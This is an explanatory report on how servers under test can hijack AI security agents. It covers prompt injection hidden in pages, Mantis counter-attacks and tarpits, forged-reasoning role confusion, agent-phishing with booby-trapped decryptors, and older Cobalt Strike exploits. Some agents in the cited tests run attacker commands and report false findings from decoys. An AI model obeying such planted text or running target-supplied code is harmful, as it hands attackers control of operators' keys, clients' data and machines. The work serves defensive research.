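# Security risks to operators of AI agents that test, scan and defend computer systems

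## Who can attack whom when an AI agent tests or defends a system?

An AI security agent is a program that uses a large language model for computer security work. The model chooses an action, the software around it runs a tool such as a network scanner or a command line, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Companies and freelance researchers use these agents to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider do things the system's owner didn't intend to allow), simulate break-ins, review suspicious code and sort security alerts. The operator is the person or organisation running the agent, and the target is the outside system, file or data that the agent examines.

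Security agents differ from most other agents in what they read. Much of it comes from strangers, some of them criminals or spies, because the job includes examining what such people leave behind. The agent can often run commands while it reads this material, with the operator's keys within reach. Whoever controls the target can therefore try to steer the agent and use it to attack the operator.

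### Three settings

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within a stated scope. HackerOne, a large platform for such programmes, has hundreds of thousands of potential targets, according to CyberScoop. The start-up XBOW ran its agent across many of the platform's programmes, reported thousands of vulnerabilities and reached the top of its US ranking. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that 85% of the human researchers in the company's latest survey are developing their AI skills (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

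In an experiment reported in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) set up a web server and had a bug-hunting agent test it. The agent ran on CAI, an open-source framework from Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics. It checked the server's headers, found nothing unusual and fetched the page. The page contained a vulnerability notice, worded like a system message, with an encoded command. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it, which would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine. The researchers stopped the test at this point, less than 20 seconds after first contact.

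The page used prompt injection, where a model mistakes text in the material an agent reads for an instruction. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's words get into the user's input or the model's standing instructions, from indirect injection, where they are in a web page or document that the model reads later. Someone attacking from a remote server has to start with indirect injection.

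Red teams simulate attacks on an organisation, normally at its own request, to find out how far a real intruder would get. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, built a decoy web server and sent testing agents against it. In an open folder, the agents found encrypted password files, the only program that could decrypt them, and a log that appeared to leak the master password. Any human tester would be tempted to download the program and try it. The agents did so after checking it for signs of malware, and one of the password files exploited a flaw in the program to run a command chosen by the attacker. The server contained no instructions to the agents. Pasquini and colleagues use the term agent-phishing for attacks in which the attacker makes a harmful file look useful for the task and the agent decides on its own to use it.

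Blue teams detect and respond to attacks, and vet software their organisation wants to use. For the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an ordinary open-source library, and asked two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to security-test it. The altered documentation recommended a script for security checks. The agents read the script and the attacker's program behind it, classified both as safe and ran them on their own machine.

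The danger is milder for defensive agents that have no command line. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a model that reads security logs, which record who connected to a system and what they sent. An attacker writes part of the log by connecting, and can word it so that the model classifies an attack as harmless. The model could not execute anything, so the worst outcome was a wrong judgement, though that can still keep a human analyst from stepping in.

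### The parts of an agent system

The language model usually runs on a provider's computers. The operator pays for access and identifies the account with an API key, a secret string of characters. Pasquini and colleagues divide everything on the operator's side into three parts.

- The orchestrator runs the loop. It sends the model the task and the history so far, receives the proposed action, checks it against any guardrails (rules or filters on what the agent may do) and issues the command. It also holds the keys and the memory of earlier jobs.
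- The worker carries out the command and is typically the only part that touches the target. In most of the tools they studied it is a copy of Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes stocked with hacking tools.
- The front end is the window or web page where the operator gives orders and reads reports.

The worker generally runs in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Sharing the kernel makes containers lightweight and quick to start, but it also weakens their isolation, because a flaw in the kernel or an overly broad permission can let a program inside the container reach the host.

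Material from the target enters this system in two ways. Text passes from the worker through the orchestrator into the model's next prompt, where it can change what the model proposes. Files and programs are saved on the worker, where they do harm only if something opens or runs them. The password trick used both routes, since text on the server made the download look worthwhile and the download then did the damage.

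Once the attacker's program runs, the attacker has remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. How much the attacker gains depends largely on which machine it is. A worker that holds no secrets, has little network access and disappears after the job offers little. The host is much more valuable, and Pasquini and colleagues got from the worker to the host, at least in part, in ten of the twelve open-source tools they audited. On a developer's laptop, there may be no separation between worker and host, because a coding agent often runs its loop, keeps its keys and executes its commands under one user account.

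### The threat model

Pasquini and colleagues give a formal threat model, which states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. In their model, a user runs an agent on the operator's machine against a remote target. The adversary controls the target and can change anything on it, including its pages, files and services, but has no other powers and no prior knowledge of the user or the agent. The adversary aims to run code on the operator's machine, if necessary by breaking out of the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the programs inside it from affecting the host.

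This attacker is weak by the standards of the field. The attacker has no stolen password or inside help, and waits for an agent to make contact rather than choosing a victim. Pasquini and colleagues also set the remaining conditions to favour the operator. They switched on every optional sandbox and guardrail, and assumed that the operator had changed all default passwords and wipes the worker after each job, even where a tool's documentation never mentions doing so. No human approves commands in their model. They write that none of the twelve tools has an approval step, although their own feature list includes an optional one for RedAmon.

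Other settings need a slightly different attacker model. In a code review, the hostile files are already on the operator's disk when the agent starts. Lee and colleagues, who examined eight coding agents, therefore assumed that an attacker either controls files inside the project folder or sits outside it and waits for the user or agent to fetch something poisoned. They ran their own commands in five of the eight agents without the user's approval. For attacks through logs, Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can only send traffic to public services, and who knows that a model will read the logs but has not seen the model's instructions.

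The agent's attacker may be someone other than the target's owner. A real intruder may already be inside a client's server when the red team's agent arrives, and a respected library becomes dangerous if someone hijacks its release process. Occasionally the owner is the attacker. The AI Now Institute cites the maintainer of jqwik, a software-testing tool, who planted text in its code telling AI agents to delete tests that use the tool. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

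One can object that most clients of a security firm have no wish to hack it, and the threat model leaves open how many targets are hostile. Pasquini and colleagues reply that military and intelligence services are taking an interest in these tools, and that in a conflict between states an operator should expect the other side to retaliate. They also argue that an agent can take the same unsafe actions by accident, through a planning error or a hallucination, so safeguards that contain a deliberately misled agent will also contain a confused one. This second reply seems right about the operator's own machine but is weaker for the client's, because an agent with legitimate access to a client's database can wreck it by mistake without leaving its sandbox.

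### What the operator has to lose

API keys are the easiest thing for a thief to turn into money, since they can be used to run expensive models on the operator's account. In one of their tests, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning got the CAI agent to send a hostile server its environment variables, the settings that a program inherits from the system it runs on, which included an API key. They point out that a single server made to look like an interesting target could collect keys from many security teams. Pasquini and colleagues also include access tokens for commercial attack software among the things an attacker could steal.

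The records of other jobs may be worth more to a thief. RedAmon keeps a full log of every session, which can include the scope of the job, the addresses of the machines under test and any passwords that the user typed into the chat. Agents' memories and logs can also hold clients' internal documents and vulnerabilities found in earlier jobs. If a client has not yet fixed one of those vulnerabilities, the thief gets a tested way into that company. Robbing one tester can take less work than breaking into each of its clients separately.

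Attackers can also exploit the operator's position on the network. IBM's red team has noted that red teams often have highly privileged access to a client's systems. Anyone who takes over a red team's control software may gain the same access. Even when there is no client to attack, an attacker can use the captured machine as a relay, so that attacks on a government website, for example, appear to come from the operator's address.

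### Attacks on testers before AI agents

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that red teams use to simulate intruders, and criminals use leaked copies of it. It plants a small program called Beacon on a machine that the red team has broken into. Beacon reports to a central "team server", and the red team reads the reports and sends commands from a console on its own computers. The reports come from a machine that belongs to somebody else, and Cobalt Strike has more than once failed to check them carefully enough.

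An early case, a flaw in Cobalt Strike's team server, came to light because someone was already exploiting it. According to the Cobalt Strike notice for version 3.5.1, the server saved downloaded files in a folder named after the internal address that the reporting machine gave, without checking that address. A hostile machine could send a specially crafted "address" that made the server write files outside the intended folder, and could then run code on the red team's server. The machine did not need to be infected, because anyone could download a Beacon and learn from it how to contact the server.

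The better-known case is CVE-2022-39197, as it is numbered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An independent researcher found that an attacker could execute code remotely by putting a malformed username into Beacon's configuration. The makers issued an emergency fix, Cobalt Strike 4.7.1, on 20 September 2022. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-39197 Detail*, the attacker first inspects a Beacon to learn its settings, then changes its username or builds a fake Beacon with a username of their own. IBM's team, which uses Cobalt Strike on behalf of clients, worked out how a username could do this. The console's display library rendered any text that began with an HTML tag as a web page, and such a page could make the console fetch a file from the attacker's server and run its code on the red-team member's computer.

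The first fix screened usernames and some other fields, but IBM then showed that it did not screen file names. A hostile machine could report a malicious file name, which triggered the attack when a red team member opened the file browser to look through the captured disk, a routine part of the job. PortSwigger's *Failed Cobalt Strike fix with buried RCE exploit now patched* reports that IBM published its findings on 17 October. The second emergency release, Cobalt Strike 4.7.2, turned off HTML parsing throughout the console instead of screening individual fields. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the original flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2023, so it had been used in real attacks.

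North Korean hackers have targeted security testers. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes a campaign that Google's Threat Analysis Group had watched for several months. The hackers set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts, posted videos of supposed exploits (at least one of them faked), and started conversations with people who study vulnerabilities. They later proposed working together and sent a project for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. The project contained the promised source code for an exploit, but also malware that ran when the researcher built the project, that is, turned the source code into a working program. In several cases, researchers followed a Twitter link to the group's blog and the visit alone infected their machines, even though Windows and the Chrome browser were fully up to date. Microsoft, which tracked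 the same group, listed penetration testers and private offensive security researchers among the targets.

The victims were professionals, including Alejandro Caceres, who owned a security research firm. He opened a booby-trapped project from someone a friend had vetted. According to The Stack, he came to no real harm because he had opened it only in a virtual machine. Google advised others to take a similar precaution by keeping separate physical or virtual machines for browsing, talking to other researchers, opening files from third parties and doing their own work.

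### What agents change

Cobalt Strike's developers could fix their console by turning off a feature the red team did not need, but an agent needs its language model to read free text and act on it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning stress that instructions and data reach the model in a single stream. CAI already wrapped the server's replies in an instruction to treat them as data, but the agent still followed the planted note. Newer models are harder to trick this way. Pasquini and colleagues found that openly worded injections were mostly ineffective by 2026, so they used files that merely look useful instead.

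Agents also routinely run what they find. People do too, and the booby-trapped Visual Studio projects relied on this, since building a project is a normal way to examine it. Still, Caceres treated the project as something that might be dangerous. The agents in the AI Now Institute's test were also cautious and inspected the program before running it. The attackers had anticipated this and included decoy source code that made the program look like a genuine security checker.

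A human tester at least sees each command before it runs, but many agents work without anyone doing so. Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review", the settings that the AI Now Institute attacked, let a second AI system approve most commands so that users can start a long job and leave it. XBOW's head of security described its bug hunter as needing "no human input", though people in the industry told CyberScoop that such programmes still take a fair amount of human management. Someone who only chooses targets and checks reports does not watch the commands as they run, and so could not stop an attack that takes 20 seconds.

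The largest change may be in how many victims one trap can catch. The North Korean group had to lure researchers to its malware by talking to them or posting links to its blog. A testing agent needs no lure because its job is to connect to strangers' servers, so a single trap can catch one agent after another. XBOW (2025) described HackerOne as offering thousands of real targets, and one hostile machine among them would be enough to catch visiting agents. Agents also resemble one another more than people do. Sprague told Zorz that, in finding bugs, adding models trained on similar data does not bring the variety that adding people does. Similar models can probably be fooled by the same tricks, too. The AI Now Institute wrote its trap for Claude Code, and it worked unchanged on Codex, a rival company's agent.

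An agent should be a safer tester than a person in one respect, because it is easier to confine. Caceres had to be careful to open a stranger's file in a safe place, whereas an operator can run each of an agent's jobs in a new container and delete it afterwards. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a few of the twelve tools they examined enforce or even suggest this.

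## How can text served by a target take control of a testing agent?

A testing agent has to read what its target sends back, and its model receives that text in the same sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) as the operator's instructions. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence on a web page that reads like an instruction can influence the prediction much as a real instruction would.

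### No firm line between data and instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's input into such a command, the visitor can add commands of their own. Developers can prevent this by sending the input separately, as a value that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. The paper calls models "inherently confusable", meaning that an outsider can get them to misuse privileges that their owner gave them.

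Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the problem to attention, the operation that determines how much each token affects the others:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each token has one row in each of the matrices Q, K and V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K scores how relevant each token is to every other. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row in K, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The output for each token is the weighted average of the rows of V. No term in the formula marks a token as trusted or untrusted, but training can teach a model to encode a token's source in its rows of Q, K and V. The formula therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning draw, and the risk depends on how well models learn to encode the source.

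*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal representations of instructions and user text in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 300 samples of each. The statistical distance between the two groups rose from about 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell steadily towards the output. So the model partly separates the two kinds of text, but the separation weakens before it produces the next token. Instructions and user text also differ in wording and subject, so some of this distance may be unrelated to the text's source.

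Developers put labels, delimiters and warnings around outside text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

### Why a planted command looks like a finding

Unlike an agent that summarises web pages, a bug-hunting agent often has a reason to run a command it finds on one, because its operator has told it to look for weaknesses and try them out. CAI, the framework that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attacked, told its agent to exploit what it found automatically if possible. They also cite training data as a reason agents run such commands, because models are trained on thousands of security documents in which someone discovers a flaw and then runs a command to exploit it.

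Suspicious text that would put off another agent can attract a security-testing agent. A scrambled string in the middle of a web page would be out of place in a holiday-booking task, but a security tester may treat it as evidence and decode it as a normal next step. The attacker can present the planted command as a way to carry out the operator's orders, so there is no need to override them. A rule against running exploit commands wouldn't help much, since it would also stop the agent from doing its job.

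### Mantis

The idea of turning this weakness against attacking agents dates from late 2024. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with developing it at the same time. Reworr and Volkov built a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts and observes attackers, with planted text that made visiting AI agents reveal themselves. The other group built Mantis, which sabotages attacking agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis as a defence, so in its experiments the agent is the intruder and the target's owner is the victim. An operator running a legitimate test would face the same mechanism.

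Mantis runs on the machine it protects, next to the real services. It is designed for a defender who doesn't know which weaknesses the machine has or which model the intruder uses. It works in four steps.

1. Decoys attract the agent. One is a file server that lets anyone log in anonymously, and another is a login page with an obvious flaw and a database error message that hints at it. Such services are common in hacking competitions, which are a major source of what models know about security.
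2. The decoy waits until the agent has broken in, and then adds an instruction to its reply. The designers had two reasons for waiting. Breaking in suggests hostile intent, and agents proved easier to steer once they had made some progress.
3. Control codes and HTML comment marks hide the instruction from a person looking at a terminal or browser. The model receives the raw text and reads it anyway.
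4. The agent carries out the instruction, which either opens its own machine to the defender or sends it somewhere harmless.

An authorised tester would fail the check for hostile intent in step 2, because clients pay testers to break into weak services.

Earlier attacks often told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Pasquini and colleagues had more success with text that congratulated the agent on nearly completing its attack, then offered a final step that looked like part of the agent's own task.

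The final step of the counter-attack opens a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine to the defender's that lets the defender run commands on the agent's machine. Models often refused to run an obvious reverse-shell command, so Mantis used instructions to download a file and run it without looking inside, which worked better. The defender could put any program in the file.

The stalling version, the "tarpit", is for defenders who worry that hacking back may be illegal, or who face an agent sandboxed so tightly that capturing it would gain them little. It sends the agent to a fake file server with endlessly nested folders whose names suggest passwords or backups. In the tests, agents kept going deeper and never turned back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at each level, which fills up the model's prompt and raises the operator's bill, though it would make a human visitor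 suspicious at once. An agent that put its latest results back into every prompt cost more to run than one that summarised them.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three open-source agents, using mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each run, the aim of Mantis was either to get a working reverse shell or to keep the agent stuck in the tarpit until its 30 rounds ran out. There were ten runs for each combination of agent, model, machine, decoy and aim. The machines were three "very easy" training targets, which made the test harder for Mantis because the agents could usually break in within a few rounds. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in between six and ten of every ten runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs overall, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95.4%.

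When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake in attacking the decoy, such as sending a badly formed web request, and moved on to a real service without ever receiving the instruction. Agents that did receive it seem to have rarely resisted.

### The attack on CAI

In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attacked CAI with a much simpler setup than Mantis, using only a basic file server and one web page. The page led a bug-hunting agent to prepare an encoded command.

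Even the agent's harmless first contact with the server helped the attack. The server's headers, the technical details sent with a page, were those of a common web program, so the agent concluded that it had found a legitimate web service. The command in the page's notice was addressed to anyone whose user had asked them to exploit the vulnerability, which made it seem authorized by the operator's own request.

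The agent correctly noted that the command would connect back to the target. It decoded the command "to see what it does" and got a reverse-shell command. The agent had recognised the command's purpose but still treated it as a way to exploit the server. By this point the session had cost less than four US cents.

The researchers intercepted the command before it ran, so no one took control of the agent's machine. In another variant, the agent itself wrote the program that connected its machine to the attacker's. While making the connection, the program printed a message that it was attempting to exploit the vulnerability.

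Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then tried 14 variants of the attack, ten times each, on agents without the guardrails that they later added to CAI.

| How the page delivered the command | Variants | Successes | Time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to run it | 2 | 20 of 20 | under 10 seconds |
| Encoded text | 4 | 39 of 40 | under 20 seconds |
| Command assembled from variables | 2 | 19 of 20 | under 18 seconds |
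| Script for the agent to save and run later | 2 | 18 of 20 | under 30 seconds |
| Look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 | under 25 seconds |
| Python code that starts another program | 1 | 8 of 10 | under 22 seconds |
| Text in comments or documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 | under 15 seconds |

In total, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded, and the mean time was about 20 seconds. The paper also reports a 100% success rate by variant, since each of the 14 variants worked at least once. The 91.4% figure better indicates what happens when an agent runs into one of these pages, but the 100% figure is still relevant to an attacker who can try again.

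Direct instructions succeeded most often, and most of the disguises lowered the success rate a little. Disguises mainly help instructions get past filters, so they matter less against an agent that has hardly any filters. The results come from a single framework, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning don't name the model it used. Their conclusion that current security agents in general are "fundamentally unsafe" without extra defences therefore goes beyond what they tested, although the Mantis results on three other agents give it some support.

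### Can a warning label backfire?

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that CAI's own "treat as data" label around the server's reply made the model trust the reply more, because the model treated the official-looking label as a sign that someone had checked the content.

This is their interpretation of a run they observed. Testing it would have required serving the same pages with and without the label and comparing the success rates. David C also cites evidence against it, from work at Microsoft which found that marking data sections can make injection harder.

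A simpler explanation is that the labels are text, which a web page can copy. Two of the pages that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning published begin with a fake copy of the marker that ends a tool's output, so whatever follows seems to come from outside the labelled block. A label can fail this way without increasing the agent's trust. For now, it is reasonable to treat labels as weak protection and the claim that they backfire as an unproven hypothesis.

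### How a model infers who is speaking

Modern models use a more formal kind of label, special tags that divide the token stream into roles: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and tool output. Developers train models to obey users and to treat tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated whether models keep track of these tags.

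They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five tags, then trained a simple classifier, called a "probe", to predict the tag from the model's internal state. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the tags themselves affect that state. This avoids the problem with the Llama measurement, where the two groups of text differed in more than their source.

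The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when the tags were correct. It scored 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, so style apparently outweighed the tags completely.

For agents, the most important case is a user-style command inside tool output. Ye and colleagues put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four open models. The probes still scored the messages as 76–88% user text and at most 20% tool output.

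These scores also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers wrote 212 wrappings for a single command to upload a file of secrets, some of which merely stated that the following text came from the user. They hid the wrapped commands in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages, 1,000 times in all. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time where it scored highest. The probe gives its score before the model starts its response.

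Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence that style is a cause, using an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. In an agent test, standard injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on all models but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. In separate chat tests, the forgeries succeeded 60% of the time with absurd arguments and 63% with plausible ones. Rephrasing them to remove the style but keep the argument reduced success from 61% to 10%.

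Role confusion explains the CAI attack fairly well, since the planted notice was worded like a system message and referred to the user's request. It probably doesn't fully explain why security agents follow commands from a target. A model could correctly identify a command as coming from the target and run it anyway, because trying out what the target reveals is part of the task. Ye and colleagues' experiments don't measure this possibility, because their agent was only summarising web pages and any command it found there was unrelated to its task. The probes also covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

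### Do planted instructions still work?

Mantis's lead author, Dario Pasquini, also led a 2026 audit of testing tools that replaced openly worded injections with agent-phishing. Pasquini and colleagues explain that agents now reliably recognise Mantis-type injections, but they give no measured rate to compare with the 95.4% from 2024.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 13 fixed lures, adapted from Mantis and a similar system called CHeaT, by planting them in 15 vulnerable web applications. The attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, and each model had three tries at each application. The agents broke into the real target in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, the same number as without the lures. Eight lures had no visible effect, and the other five added one or two actions to the agent's work. Agents ignored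 commands unrelated to the weakness they were pursuing, and dropped clues that were more tempting after a quick check.

This was a weaker test of Mantis than it may appear, because Wang and colleagues put the lures in page comments and similar places from the start. Mantis delivers its instruction just after the agent has broken into a decoy, which is when Pasquini's team had found agents easiest to steer. A full rerun of Mantis on current models would be more informative.

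In the role-confusion experiments, too, standard injections mostly failed, but forged reasoning worked on the same models more than half the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have memorised what familiar attacks look like and still can't reliably tell where text comes from. They cite research in which human attackers, free to revise their attempts, came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. Someone running a hostile server can also revise its text each time an agent visits and doesn't follow the injected instructions. However, the models that Ye and colleagues attacked were older than the ones in Pasquini's audit, and newer models may resist forged reasoning better. An operator with a current model can probably expect it to ignore a note like the one that worked on CAI, but has much less reason to expect it to ignore text that an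 attacker has tuned against that model.

Attackers can also mislead an agent without planting instructions. AgentSnare's own decoy uses a small language model to invent files, passwords and database records as the agent explores, keeping each consistent with what the agent has already seen. About half of the agents' actions were spent on the decoy, and no agent broke into a real target in any of the 60 pairings. Of the agents' 724 valid claims to have completed the task, 648 rested on evidence from the decoy, so an operator who relied on these agents would have received mostly false findings. The decoy pursues Mantis's aim of stalling agents, but without planted instructions. Agent-phishing likewise continues Mantis's counter-attack without them.

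## How can a target get its code run without giving the agent any instruction?

A model can learn to recognise an instruction hidden in outside text. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the file. The assistant had an easier job than a security agent, because it was instructed not to run anything requested in an email and not to reply. Obvious injections at the start of a batch also made the assistant more likely to treat later emails as suspicious, so Irarrázaval had to start a fresh session for each email.

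An attacker therefore has good reason to leave instructions out altogether, as agent-phishing does.

### Two decisions

The trap works only if the agent decides to download a file from the target and then to run it. Pasquini and colleagues set up their decoy servers so that each decision would look sensible. The agent will download the file only if it seems necessary for the job and there is no practical way to use it except on the agent's own machine. The file must then pass any inspection the agent carries out before running it.

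The researchers attribute the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, a model's tendency to take shortcuts to whatever its training rewarded. A testing agent's goal is to break in, so the attacker arranges things so that the agent has to run the harmful file to reach what looks like a successful break-in, such as a set of working passwords. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

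Others had already deceived agents without instructing them. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (*Cloak, Honey, Trap*) built decoys that exploit models' biases, limited memory and way of splitting text into tokens. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that most of these techniques needed no prompt injection and that together they protected all eleven test machines. For agents that browse the web, *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) lists five kinds of lure, including false urgency and forged identities. Agent-phishing is closest to the kind it calls "contextual integration", where the attacker adds a step to a task the agent is already doing.

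### The password vault

Pasquini and colleagues' password trick imitates a developer's web server. The server holds encrypted files, or "vaults", in a format the researchers invented, so none of the agent's usual tools can read them. According to a manual, the accompanying program is the only way to decrypt a vault. The master password appears in a log that looks like a leftover from an automated software build, in which somebody ran the program with the password typed out in full.

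Developers do leak passwords like this, and looking for such leaks is part of a tester's job. A filter that searches for planted instructions won't detect this attack, because it contains none.

The program also works as its manual describes. It decrypts vaults, checks that they are well formed and prints an error if the password is wrong. Pasquini and colleagues found that a fully working program made agents much less suspicious, especially after the hidden attack had run. By then the agent had the password it was looking for and the program had exited normally, so the agent had no reason to warn its operator. Agents in the AgentSnare tests had dropped tempting clues after a quick check, but a quick check of this program would only confirm that it works.

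### Why a flawed program passes inspection

The strongest models inspected the program before running it, looking for familiar signs of malware such as unexplained network connections, attempts to keep running in the background, or scrambled code. When they found one, they usually looked more closely and often discovered the attack. The researchers could explain away some of the signs with a cover story, but they found it more reliable to leave malicious code out of the program.

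They gave the program a bug instead. It fails to check for one combination of values in the files it reads, and one of the vaults is malformed to exploit this. The program handles ordinary vaults correctly, but when it opens this one, it runs a command that the attacker has hidden inside.

Honest developers often make this sort of mistake. An agent that checks whether the program contains malicious code will correctly conclude that it doesn't, because the harm comes from combining the program with a particular file. The Cobalt Strike flaws worked the same way, in that the tester ran legitimate software and the target supplied a malformed username or file name. Those attackers needed a flaw in a product the tester already used, but in agent-phishing the attacker supplies both the software and the file, and so can choose the flaw.

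Any use of the program on the malformed vault runs the hidden command, even a request to describe the vault without decrypting it. A careful agent that tried this seemingly harmless request to test whether the program is safe would therefore give the attacker control.

The researchers built two other decoys for their main experiment, both with source code for the agent to read. One was an encrypted bundle of settings that appeared to hold a company's production secrets. Its flaw took effect only on decryption, so an agent that began with a more cautious command would have seen nothing wrong and might have concluded that the bundle was safe. The other was a database backup that passed a cryptographic integrity check. Such a check can rule out changes by anyone without the key, but not malice by whoever made the file.

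### The 180 runs

Pasquini and colleagues tested the three decoys on six models and ten agent designs, running each combination once. Each run used two new containers, one for the decoy and one for the agent. The agent was told to carry out a full penetration test, and the models were told that the environment was untrusted. A run ended when the agent triggered the trap, declared the job finished or reached 70 turns. The attack counted as a success if the hidden command created a marker file on the agent's side.

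The table gives the number of successful attacks in each set of ten runs.

| Model | Password vault | Settings bundle | Database backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 of 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 29 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 |

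The attack succeeded in 176 of the 180 runs, or 97.8%. In the other four, the model's safety training made it refuse to begin the penetration test. Every agent that started the test found, downloaded, inspected and ran the program. The refusals offer little protection, because an operator would probably reword the request or switch to another model.

The results hardly differ between models, which is surprising because resistance to ordinary prompt injection varies. NIST found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, and in some cases easier to trick into running malware. In this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed every time. Training a model to resist planted instructions seems to give it little protection against a trap that contains no instructions, although a test that nearly every model fails can't reveal small differences.

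### How much the figure can bear

There were no escapes in the 176 runs that got under way. If the runs were independent, that would suggest a true escape rate below about 2%, but they weren't, because they all used the same three traps. The experiment is strong evidence that these traps work on mid-2026 models, and much weaker evidence about new traps that others might build.

Pasquini and colleagues also chose this style of attack because they had found it particularly reliable, so the three decoys weren't a random sample. They don't report how many designs they tried and discarded. The vault server was basic and gave the agent few other leads to follow. On a large company's network, an agent could run out of time before it found the bait, or break in by another route and never need it.

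The "ten agents" were reconstructions that the researchers made by extracting each tool's standing instructions and main functions and rebuilding them in OpenCode, an open-source framework for coding agents. They left out two of the twelve tools in their audit, Artemis and nebula, because they couldn't reproduce them faithfully. The rebuilt agents probably resembled one another more than the originals do, so the tests covered less variety than ten separate tools would. I expect the rebuilding to matter less than the choice of decoys, since the decision to run a file depends mostly on the model, and the researchers also checked the attacks by hand from start to finish. However, they ran each combination only once, which is too few to tell whether one design is slightly safer than another.

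The researchers didn't put an openly malicious program in the same decoys, so they couldn't measure how much the hidden flaw contributes beyond the attractive setting. They also didn't test human professionals, some of whom would surely have run the program too.

All four researchers work for Cracken, which sells an AI platform for testing organisations' defences. The platform competes with the tools in the audit, so the company stands to gain if they look unsafe. But the researchers have also released BlackSea, an open-source defensive system based on the same tricks, so sceptics can try the tricks on their own agents.

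### When inspection is too much work

The security firm Praetorian tested a client's desktop application in which Claude Opus 4.5 could run programs in a sandbox. The model decoded scrambled scripts and blocked them, inspected every script in a folder before running the folder, and reread files each time in case someone had swapped them. The testers then gave it a harmful program along with the source code of a different, harmless one. Because the program was hard to examine, the model read the source code instead, concluded that the program was safe and ran it. Friendly Fire, the attack on code-reviewing agents presented in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026), relies on a similar mismatch between program and source code. Praetorian's testers asked the model to run the file, so their test supports only the finding that an agent can misjudge whether a program is safe, not that it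 will choose to run one unasked.

Two tests from November 2026 involved either ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent that criminals have used in real break-ins, or models that commonly power it. The investment firm a16z crypto put a series of verification challenges in front of a target and presented heavily scrambled programs as necessary steps. Scrambling the program raised the share of runs in which the agent executed it from under 10% to nearly 100%, according to Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), an AI-written news report. The firm ran about 100 trials on small open models such as GLM 5.3 Flash.

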